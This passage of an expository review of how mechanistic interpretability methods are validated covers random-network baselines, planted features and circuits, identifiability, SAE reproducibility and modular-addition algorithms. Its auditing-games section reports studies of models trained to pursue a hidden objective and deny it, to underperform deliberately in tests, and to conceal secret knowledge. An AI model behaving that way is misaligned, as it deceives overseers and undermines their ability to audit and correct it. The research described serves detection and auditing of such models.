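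But red lights, stop signs and pedestrians are all reasons to brake, so a feature that only meant "brake" would pass the same test. To tell these meanings apart, the researchers would need to predict what stays the same when they amplify the feature. Amplifying a red-light feature should make the car stop without changing its position in the lane, whereas amplifying a pedestrian feature might make it leave more room at the side of the road.

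## Do the tests give the right answer where it is known?

A match between a feature's activations and its effects, as in the self-driving study, is little evidence that the feature's label is right unless wrongly labelled features match less often. To estimate a test's likelihood ratio, researchers need networks where they already know which claims are true. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a test that finds a learned mechanism there has given a false positive. If someone plants a mechanism in a network and the test misses it, that is a false negative.

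Suppose a test accepts 12 of 40 claims about random networks and 36 of 40 true claims about planted mechanisms. The rates are 0.3 and 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Small samples make such estimates rough. A test that accepts none of 20 false claims may still have a false acceptance rate of 14%, since a test with that rate would accept none of 20 about one time in 20.

### Saliency maps and control tasks

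Some, but not all, saliency maps failed the random-weights check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran in 2018. They randomised the classifiers' weights layer by layer, from the output backwards. Maps from some methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed and still outlined the object in the picture, but simpler gradient maps did change.

Probes have a different weakness, because a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed *control tasks* to detect this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always have label 7 and "run" always label 2. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's label.

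Hewitt and Liang subtracted a probe's accuracy on a control task with random labels from its accuracy on the real task, and called the difference *selectivity*. Small neural-network probes did almost as well on the random labels as on real parts of speech. Linear probes did as well as these on parts of speech but much worse on the random labels, so their success was better evidence about the network.

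### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
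- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same, except that it kept the trained vectors for the tokens;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, which destroyed all information about the text.

The test used 100 features sampled from each SAE. A language model labeled each feature in the usual way. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

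The trained and random models had similar scores at every size, while the control stayed near 0.5. The paper shows the averages as curves, but it also lists a few randomly sampled features with their scores. These are the figures for ten features each from layers 0 to 16 of the largest model:

| Version | Lowest and highest score | Average | Scores above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.92 | 9 of 10 |
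| Random, with trained token vectors | 0.62 to 0.97 | 0.83 | 7 of 10 |
| Control | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |

Ten features are too few to show whether the trained model is better. If the measured rates are accurate, a score above 0.8 favors the hypothesis that training produced the feature by a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3.

Many of the labels for the random networks correctly describe when a feature is active. For example, one feature in layer 16 responds to the word "record" and is labeled that way. A random network gives every occurrence of "record" the same starting vector, and its random layers transform that vector similarly each time, so an SAE can find a direction for the word. The label is wrong only if someone takes it to describe something the network has learned.

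Other labels scored well even though they were wrong. The label "references to physical body parts or objects held in the hand" scored 0.92 for a feature in layer 12 of a random network. The feature's five example passages all contain the word "hand", but in three of them it is part of "on the other hand".

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks look orderly. Text may already consist of many sparse features, which random layers preserve, or the layers may add sparse structure themselves. They found some support for both in toy experiments. When they passed pure noise through a small random MLP, an SAE could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as it could when the input was made of sparse features.

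The trained and random networks did differ in a way that the scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has zero entropy. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The trained models also had features that were widely spread and well described by their labels, such as one for numbers that serve as identifiers in addresses and formal documents. Critics of the study argued that single-token features are the easiest to label, so a high average score may mean only that a network has many of them.

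In earlier comparisons, trained networks had done better than random ones. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer transformer with a random one and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues studied networks that play chess and Othello, where anyone can check whether a feature matches the state of the board. SAEs trained on random versions of these networks did far worse. So some measures can distinguish trained networks from random ones, but average label scores are a poor choice for this.

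Heap and colleagues first suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. In a later version of their paper, they withdrew this and claimed only that high average scores are insufficient proof of learned computation. Their results support the weaker claim, because SAEs may still reveal what a trained network has learned even if they also score well on a randomly initialized one.

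### Random parts inside the autoencoder

One can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this mainly with Gemma 2 2B. In one variant, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder, which determines when each is used, was trained. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixed when each entry would be active. A milder variant trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more.

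The mild variant came close to ordinary SAEs on every measure. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. It did as well or better at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures cannot confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

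But the directions in that variant could still change a good deal. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction it has learned. By comparison, two random directions in this model's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly frozen variants, which are closer to a real null model, did worse on most measures. They explained about 60% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of one common design. On the editing test, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. Only about 30% of entries with a random encoder had label scores above 0.7.

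The exception was a test of how well the best single entry predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story. SAEs with random directions scored 0.70, the same as ordinary ones, and those with a random encoder scored 0.65. Among more than 73,000 entries, some will track almost any concept by chance. So finding an entry that matches a concept is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept, unless the researcher also reports how well the best entry in a random dictionary predicts it.

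### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists had a similar problem when testing many candidates. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. A standard analysis found signals in the salmon's brain that seemed to follow the task. Such an analysis divides the brain scan into thousands of small cubes and tests each one. If a researcher tests 8,000 cubes and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.001, about eight will pass by chance. Bennett and colleagues had deliberately left out the correction for running so many tests.

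*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has dead salmon of its own, since saliency maps, probes, SAEs and some causal methods all produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes running the whole analysis again on randomised versions of the network and calculating a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

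B is the number of random networks. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 82% accuracy, and 3 of 100 random networks reach 82% or more. Then p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1) = 4/101, or about 0.04. The added 1s count the trained network as part of the group, so p can never be zero. If none of the 100 had reached 82%, p would be 1/101, or about 0.01. At least 20 random networks are needed for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible p with 20 is 1/21, or about 0.048.

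The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer does better than guessing | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better than always choosing the commonest tag | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
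| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia 160M | Far better than guessing, even from the token vectors alone | The final layers are significantly better |

The sentiment test measures what BERT's trained weights add over a random network. Words such as "awful" reveal the mood of a review, and a random network passes them on in a form that a linear probe can use. On this task, with 1,000 sentences, the trained weights added too little to detect, but this does not show that BERT has no information about sentiment.

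The conclusions researchers can draw from a random network depend on which parts they randomise. In the geography experiment, the random networks kept the trained token vectors, which already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly. If the researchers had also randomised the token vectors, they could not have told whether the 45% came from the trained vectors or the trained layers.

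Testing many features without correcting for the number of tests can produce false positives, as in the salmon study. With a Bonferroni correction, a researcher who tests 1,000 features at the 0.05 level needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less for each, which takes at least 19,999 random networks. Comparing the best feature in the trained network with the best feature in each random network requires fewer networks, because it accounts for the search in a single test.

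Passing such a test is only a first step, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Comparison with a random network tests only one rival explanation, that the result doesn't depend on training. A direction for hot drinks would beat the random networks as easily as a direction for coffee, so the test can't distinguish them. But it takes little effort, and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) include it in the auditing guidelines they propose in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They ask researchers to run a method on such baselines and check that its results get worse.

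### Testing circuits against random circuits

Claudia Shi and colleagues developed hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. By their strictest criteria, an ideal circuit does the task as well as the full model, has no superfluous connections, and leaves no information about the task in the rest of the model.

The test of whether a circuit does as well as the model compares the two input by input. If they are equally good, each should do better on about half the inputs. A circuit that does slightly worse on 90 of 100 inputs fails, even if its average score is almost the same as the model's. This is much stricter than the usual faithfulness score, which uses only the average.

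They also used two easier tests that compare the proposed circuit with random circuits from the same model. The first measures whether the proposed circuit preserves the behaviour better than a random one, and the second measures whether removing it does more damage.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier work. Two came from transformers whose weights a program had set to carry out a known algorithm, and both met the ideal criteria. The other four came from trained transformers and met the criteria to varying degrees. They were the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit, one that completes a span of years with a later year, and one that predicts argument names in the documentation of Python functions.

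The two built circuits passed, so the criteria can be met. The shortfalls of the other circuits therefore suggest that those circuits are incomplete, include parts they don't need, or belong to networks that do not confine a task to one small set of parts.

### Transformers with known circuits

The built circuits came from Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023. It translates short programs into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the text "x a x x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

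Tracr gives each variable in the program its own direction in the activations. In this example, an MLP writes 1 along one direction if the current token is x and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages these numbers by attending equally to every position so far, and writes the result along another direction. Anyone can compare a proposed circuit with the program, connection by connection.

In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models to check ACDC, a method that finds circuits automatically. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It replaces the information that passes along each connection, either with zeros or with information from another input, and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. With suitable settings, it recovered both circuits. Raising the threshold leaves fewer unnecessary connections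 in the circuit (false positives) but deletes more necessary ones (false negatives). Researchers can count both kinds of error in a compiled model because they already know its circuit.

Most compiled weights are zero, unlike those of trained networks. Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic in 2024 with InterpBench, a collection of transformers each trained to contain a chosen circuit. During training, they patched activations from one input into another and adjusted the weights until the output matched the intended algorithm's prediction. They also patched the parts outside the circuit and trained the network so that this did not change its output. The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary networks, but the circuit is known.

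ACDC did well on InterpBench, and so did a faster method that estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. Both methods look for parts whose patching changes the output, and InterpBench trains its networks so that patching has exactly the effects it should have given the known circuit. The benchmark may therefore overstate how well these methods work on ordinary networks. It also cannot measure how well they handle backup heads or other self-repair, unless someone builds those into the networks too.

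### Planted features that autoencoders miss

Korznikov and colleagues planted features as well. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 entries and about 20 active at once. They counted a planted feature as found if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

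When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. One found 3 out of 3,200. The Top-k SAE found 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to recover them, and the other designs must have failed for some other reason.

In a second version, some features were thousands of times rarer than others, as seems to be true in language. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation. The Top-k SAE now found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

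These results are direct evidence that a dictionary can reconstruct well and still have the wrong features. They also count against concluding that a network lacks a feature because the dictionary does. Even the best design missed more than half of the planted features, so a network may represent a rare kind of deception that its dictionary has no entry for.

### A hidden labelling rule

In some tests, the person who knows the answer keeps it secret. In February 2023 Stephen Casper published two small networks he trained on labels from hidden rules, and challenged others to recover the rules by studying how the networks worked. One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes with no obvious connection to the digits.

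Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved this one within a few months. They concluded that the label depended on how closely a picture resembled a fixed template, and Casper confirmed their answer.

Secrecy removes a bias that affects most interpretability research, because the solvers could not adjust their standards to fit an answer they already liked. But Casper confirmed only the rule behind the labels. The network had learned that rule only approximately, and it could have done so by various internal steps. To check their account of those steps, the solvers still had to use interventions and examine the weights, as with any other network.

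### Auditing games

In March 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations described a much larger test of this kind. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it.

The objective concerned *reward models*, which stand in for human judges by scoring a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes of any kind if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and to deny doing so. The model also exploited errors left out of this second stage, so it seemed to be pursuing a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than just repeating a list of habits.

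Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not discover the objective.

The successful teams used SAEs, among other tools. A team could look for suspicious features that were active in the model's replies, then find the invented documents about reward models by reading the training passages that activated those features most. But teams could also find these documents with an ordinary text search, so the game does not show that they needed SAEs. A fair comparison would give some teams the training data without SAEs and others SAEs without the training data.

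Also, every team in the game examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the result is evidence of how often auditors find a real objective, but not of how often they would report an imaginary one. In December 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues published a study of deliberate underperformance that included models with nothing to hide. One team trained some of the models to hide their abilities in tests, and another team could not reliably pick those models out, even with access to the models' internals.

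Other studies have compared interpretability with simpler tools. In October 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use secret knowledge while denying that they had it. For example, a model might write as if it knew the user was a woman. SAEs helped an automated auditor guess the secrets, but the most effective technique overall was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue, which requires no interpretability.

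AuditBench, published in early 2026, extends such games to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only generated varied prompts and collected the answers. Some tools that gave useful evidence on their own did not make the agent more successful, perhaps because it misread their output or spent time on false leads. So when an agent loses such a game, we cannot tell from the loss whether the features were wrong or the agent used them badly.

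### Are planted mechanisms too tidy?

One objection to all these tests is that planted mechanisms are easier to find than those a network learns by itself. There is good evidence of this for hidden objectives. In October 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues compared language models before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference between the two models' activations revealed the subject even on the first few words of unrelated text. When the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, most of this trace disappeared. An auditor who finds a planted objective may therefore have detected traces of the training used to plant it. AuditBench also supports the objection, since the agent had more success with models trained on invented documents than with models trained on examples of the behaviour.

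However, the features that Korznikov and colleagues planted in their artificial activations may be unusually hard to separate. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, five times the figure for Gemma 2 2B, so the planted features interfered with one another more than random directions in a real model would. Korznikov and colleagues assume that more realistic data would only make the task harder, because real features occur together in complicated ways. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, and a real model's extra dimensions might compensate.

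Failure on a planted mechanism is also not always a fair reason to reject a method. Tracr models keep every variable in its own direction, so an SAE has nothing to separate. A poor result on them would be little evidence about SAEs on language models, which probably do mix their features. A failure is stronger evidence against a method when the planted structure satisfies the method's assumptions. This was the case for the SAEs that found 3 of 3,200 features, because the planted structure consisted of sums of sparse directions, as SAEs assume.

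Researchers can also vary the tidiness of a test case to measure how much it affects the result. The Top-k SAE found 99.9% of the planted features when all were equally common, but 43% when some were more common than others, which made the data more like language. If real features are as uneven as in the second version, quoting 99.9% as the method's success rate on real networks would overstate it by at least a factor of two. Similar experiments could add features that occur together, backup copies of a circuit, or an objective that emerges from ordinary training instead of from invented documents.

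## Is there only one correct set of features or circuits?

Korznikov and colleagues could score their SAEs because they had planted the features. An ordinary language model has no planted features to score against, and several different sets of features or circuits might fit everything that researchers measure.

A quantity is *identifiable* if only one value fits the evidence and the stated assumptions. In the adding network, the first patch could not show whether the site held a + b, a + c or b + c. Until a second source input separated them, these claims formed an *equivalence class*, a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well.

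Sceptics argue that published claims about features and circuits often have many alternatives that would score equally well on the same test, and that researchers report one as if it were the only one. A better score on that test would not help, since the alternatives would score just as well.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, make this charge against much of the field. They borrow from econometrics the idea of an *identification assumption*, a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages, for example, has to say why the people who joined it would otherwise have earned as much as those who didn't. Interpretability methods need such assumptions too:

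| Method | Typical result | One assumption that the causal claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The patch does not open a path that the network normally leaves unused |
| Sparse autoencoder | Steering along an entry changes the text | The dictionary recovers the network's own directions and not an arbitrary rotation of them |
| Causal abstraction | An algorithm predicts the patched outputs | The search found a real match and not a statistical accident |
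| Probing with ablation | Ablating a part changes behaviour | The ablation removes everything the network represents about the concept |

Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten papers, including the original study of the indirect-object circuit. None had a section setting them out, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without explaining why that score would single out the claimed cause. Only two, both critiques of existing methods, clearly distinguished whether an explanation scores well from whether the score singles out the claimed cause.

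These counts are weak evidence of how common the omission is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person did all the coding. They reported that a second audit, of 30 papers with two coders, also found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only basic details such as the title and abstract, which would seldom show whether a paper has such a section. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, compared with about 42% expected by chance.

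Lin and Liu say their proposal does not depend on the counts. They want any paper that makes a causal claim to state that the claim is causal, explain how the evidence is supposed to settle it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and state what would change if the assumptions failed. A paper on the French direction might say that ablating d lowers the probability of French words, and that this shows a role for French only if the ablation leaves other information intact. It could test that assumption by checking whether the model's answers about geography also get worse. If they did, the claim would be only about d and whatever else overlaps with it.

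Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the kind of evidence they need, using three rungs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Roughly, association covers the claim that the coffee direction correlates with coffee, and intervention covers the claim that the network uses it. A researcher who changes some activations and finds that a model refuses more requests can claim that effect for the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism. Counterfactuals, the highest rung, concern a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that succeeded.

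By this standard, many claims are stronger than their evidence supports. Researchers often treat an SAE's directions as the network's unique set of concepts, although low reconstruction error is only associational evidence. They may also describe a circuit as the key cause of a behaviour when ablating it has only shown an effect on the prompts tested.

The highest rung should be easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine, where nobody can rerun a patient's illness with a different treatment. A researcher can rerun the same jailbreak with one activation changed and see whether the model refuses. But the result doesn't show whether she changed only the thing named in her claim, so more than one explanation in the equivalence class may still fit it.

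Its size depends on what she can do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. She can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but she can with a magnet. Similarly, nobody can separate a representation of sentiment from one of topic using only texts in which sentiment and topic always change together.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

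The sceptics' most striking evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in the form of logic gates.

An even smaller invented network shows how several explanations can fit. It has three hidden neurons:

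n₁ = a + b

n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

n₃ = a + b

output = 0.5n₁ + 0.5n₃ − 2n₂

| a | b | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A researcher has to choose a cut-off to read n₁ as a logic gate. It is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as true, and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. n₃ can also be either, while n₂ can only be AND. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, so at least one neuron has to be an OR gate. That leaves three readings: n₁ is OR and n₃ is AND, n₁ is AND and n₃ is OR, or both are OR. All three are consistent with every number in the table.

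Méloux and colleagues searched their XOR network in two ways. First, they listed all its circuits and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. There were 85, and each could be read as logic gates in an average of about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched either one under every interchange intervention. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

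As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the second, excluding networks where a search found none. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

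But the totals exaggerate the disagreement, because they count two circuits separately even if they differ by one unimportant connection, and count the same algorithm twice if it is found in two places. If a network contains two working copies of a mechanism, both explanations are true and a complete account would mention both. The first search also required only the right answers on XOR's four possible inputs, with some noise, which is very little evidence for any explanation to fit. It is still worrying that both candidate algorithms passed the interventions in the same network. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that large language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

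### Fifty copies of a fly's visual system

Researchers may also find different circuits because they ask slightly different questions, as a study of a fruit-fly model shows. The model, *flyvis*, is a neural network wired according to a map of the connections among 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. Its developers trained 50 copies to estimate how a scene is moving. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) searched each copy for a small set of cell types that would preserve the responses of T4 and T5, the fly's motion-detecting cells.

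The search found an adequate set in 25 of the 50 copies. Silencing T4 and T5 almost abolished the tested motion behaviour in 40 copies, but not in the other 10. A circuit found in one copy may therefore be a poor guide to another. The circuit in any one copy could still be identifiable, though, because separately trained networks may really work differently.

Differences within a single copy matter more for the sceptics' argument. For each of six copies, Dhawan described the circuit both as a set of cell types and as a set of connections. The first description needed 4 to 9 added cell types, and the second needed 13 to 31 added kinds of connection. These units are not directly comparable, but how compact the circuit appears depends on which description is used. When Dhawan also required the responses to be neither too weak nor too strong, only two of the six sets of cell types still passed.

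Rankings of individual connections were just as sensitive to the method. Dhawan measured the effect of replacing each connection's signal with its average, then compared the results with a quick gradient-based estimate. The rank correlation was 0.87 when the estimate also used the average, but 0.13 when it used zero instead. Researchers who identify the most important connections therefore need to report what they replaced the signals with.

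### Dictionaries from different starting points

Some researchers hope to list everything a model represents so that they can verify, for example, that it will never lie. This requires the network to have one definite set of features, each with its own direction, from which all its activations are built. Lewis Smith called this idea the *strong feature hypothesis* and questioned it in 2024.

If the hypothesis is true and SAEs find the features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn much the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched entries between the two dictionaries to be as similar as possible, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine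 similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

For one MLP in Pythia 160M, 42% of the 32,768 dictionary entries were shared, and for a dictionary of 131,000 entries in Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of entries without a partner. With nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these entries had good labels. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87.

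SAEs trained with a penalty on the strengths agreed much better than Top-k SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also learned that all the SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed. Some earlier evidence that features match from one layer to the next came from that collection, and the matches may partly reflect the shared seed.

SAEs of different sizes also learn different features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 entries, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and found that 657 entries in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text containing that phrase, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error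 rose by 0.59, twice the increase in the larger one's, so the smaller SAE was missing something.

The larger dictionaries had a different fault. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE may learn six entries, one for each, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine entries, one for each combination, and use only one. If "blue" and "square" lie at right angles and each has strength 1, the usual penalty is 2 for two separate entries but √2, or about 1.41, for a single "blue square" entry. Training therefore encourages the larger SAE to combine features, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

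Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary of 49,152 entries. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, "German", and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, so the descriptions were informative. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and a direction made of parts can still be a unit. For example, the network might use the whole Einstein direction to retrieve facts about him.

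### Stable subspaces

When a feature does not reappear in a new dictionary, the new dictionary may still cover the same part of the activation space with other directions. For example, one dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). In each set, the directions have length one and are at right angles to one another, so either set can describe any point in three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so by the 0.7 standard the two dictionaries share no features.

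Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in 96 Top-k SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Each had 16,384 entries and was trained on the same layer of GPT-2. In a typical dictionary, about 52% of the entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in nearly all the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in almost none. Removing some of the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries tended to respond to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words.

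The unstable entries differed between dictionaries but spanned much the same space. The main directions of that space in one dictionary described another dictionary's unstable entries almost as well as the second dictionary's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 repeatedly, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a subspace is therefore enough to make them unstable, though this doesn't prove that crowding caused all the unstable features in GPT-2.

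The result is also less specific than it sounds, because by one measure the unstable entries spread over about 60% of the available dimensions. A subspace that large would contain about 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so we learn very little about a feature from knowing that it lies there.

Stability has one advantage over label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, there were almost no stable entries, but the labels could still score well.

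### Two ways to add on a clock

Rival explanations are less of a problem if researchers can find a measurement for which they predict different results. The best example concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this kind of addition. It placed each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the number at which the sums wrap round and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbours sit. The network then combined the two points using standard identities from trigonometry:

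cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The result is a point at the sum of the two angles. To score each possible answer c, the network compared that point with the point for c:

score(c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0). Applying the identities to these two points gives (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87.

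Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to follow the network's training. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), they devised two measures of progress and found three phases, in which the network memorised sums, formed the circuit and then cleaned up.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the *clock* and found that similar networks often do something else. Their *pizza* method also begins by placing numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 6, the halfway point is (−0.75, −0.43). All pairs with the same sum have halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the point is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

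The weakness of this method is that some halfway points lie close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The scores have an extra factor to reflect this:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

Four sums that all equal 2 on the 12-hour clock show the difference:

| Sum | Difference between the numbers | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
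| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and a pizza network with only one circle cannot add them. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. As a result, clock and pizza networks can both give correct answers. Both also place the numbers on circles, so we cannot distinguish them by their behaviour or by a picture of those circles.

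Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to compare two kinds of network on addition modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. The other had constant attention weights, which made it harder for the network to multiply numbers together, which the clock algorithm requires.

The first was how an answer's score changes when the points for a and b move slightly. The pizza starts by averaging the points, so moving either one has the same effect. In the clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The similarity of the two effects, where 1 means identical, was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

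The second was how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between the numbers. For each difference, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the scores varied among pairs with that difference. They then averaged these values and divided by the variation over all pairs. In an ideal pizza, pairs with the same difference have the same score, so the result is 0. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

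They also reduced each network to a single circle. As the pizza formula predicts, the network with constant attention then failed completely at particular differences, and its overall accuracy fell to 33%. With one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this network's scores. The clock formula was wrong for this network but still explained 75%, which might have satisfied a researcher who had considered only that formula.

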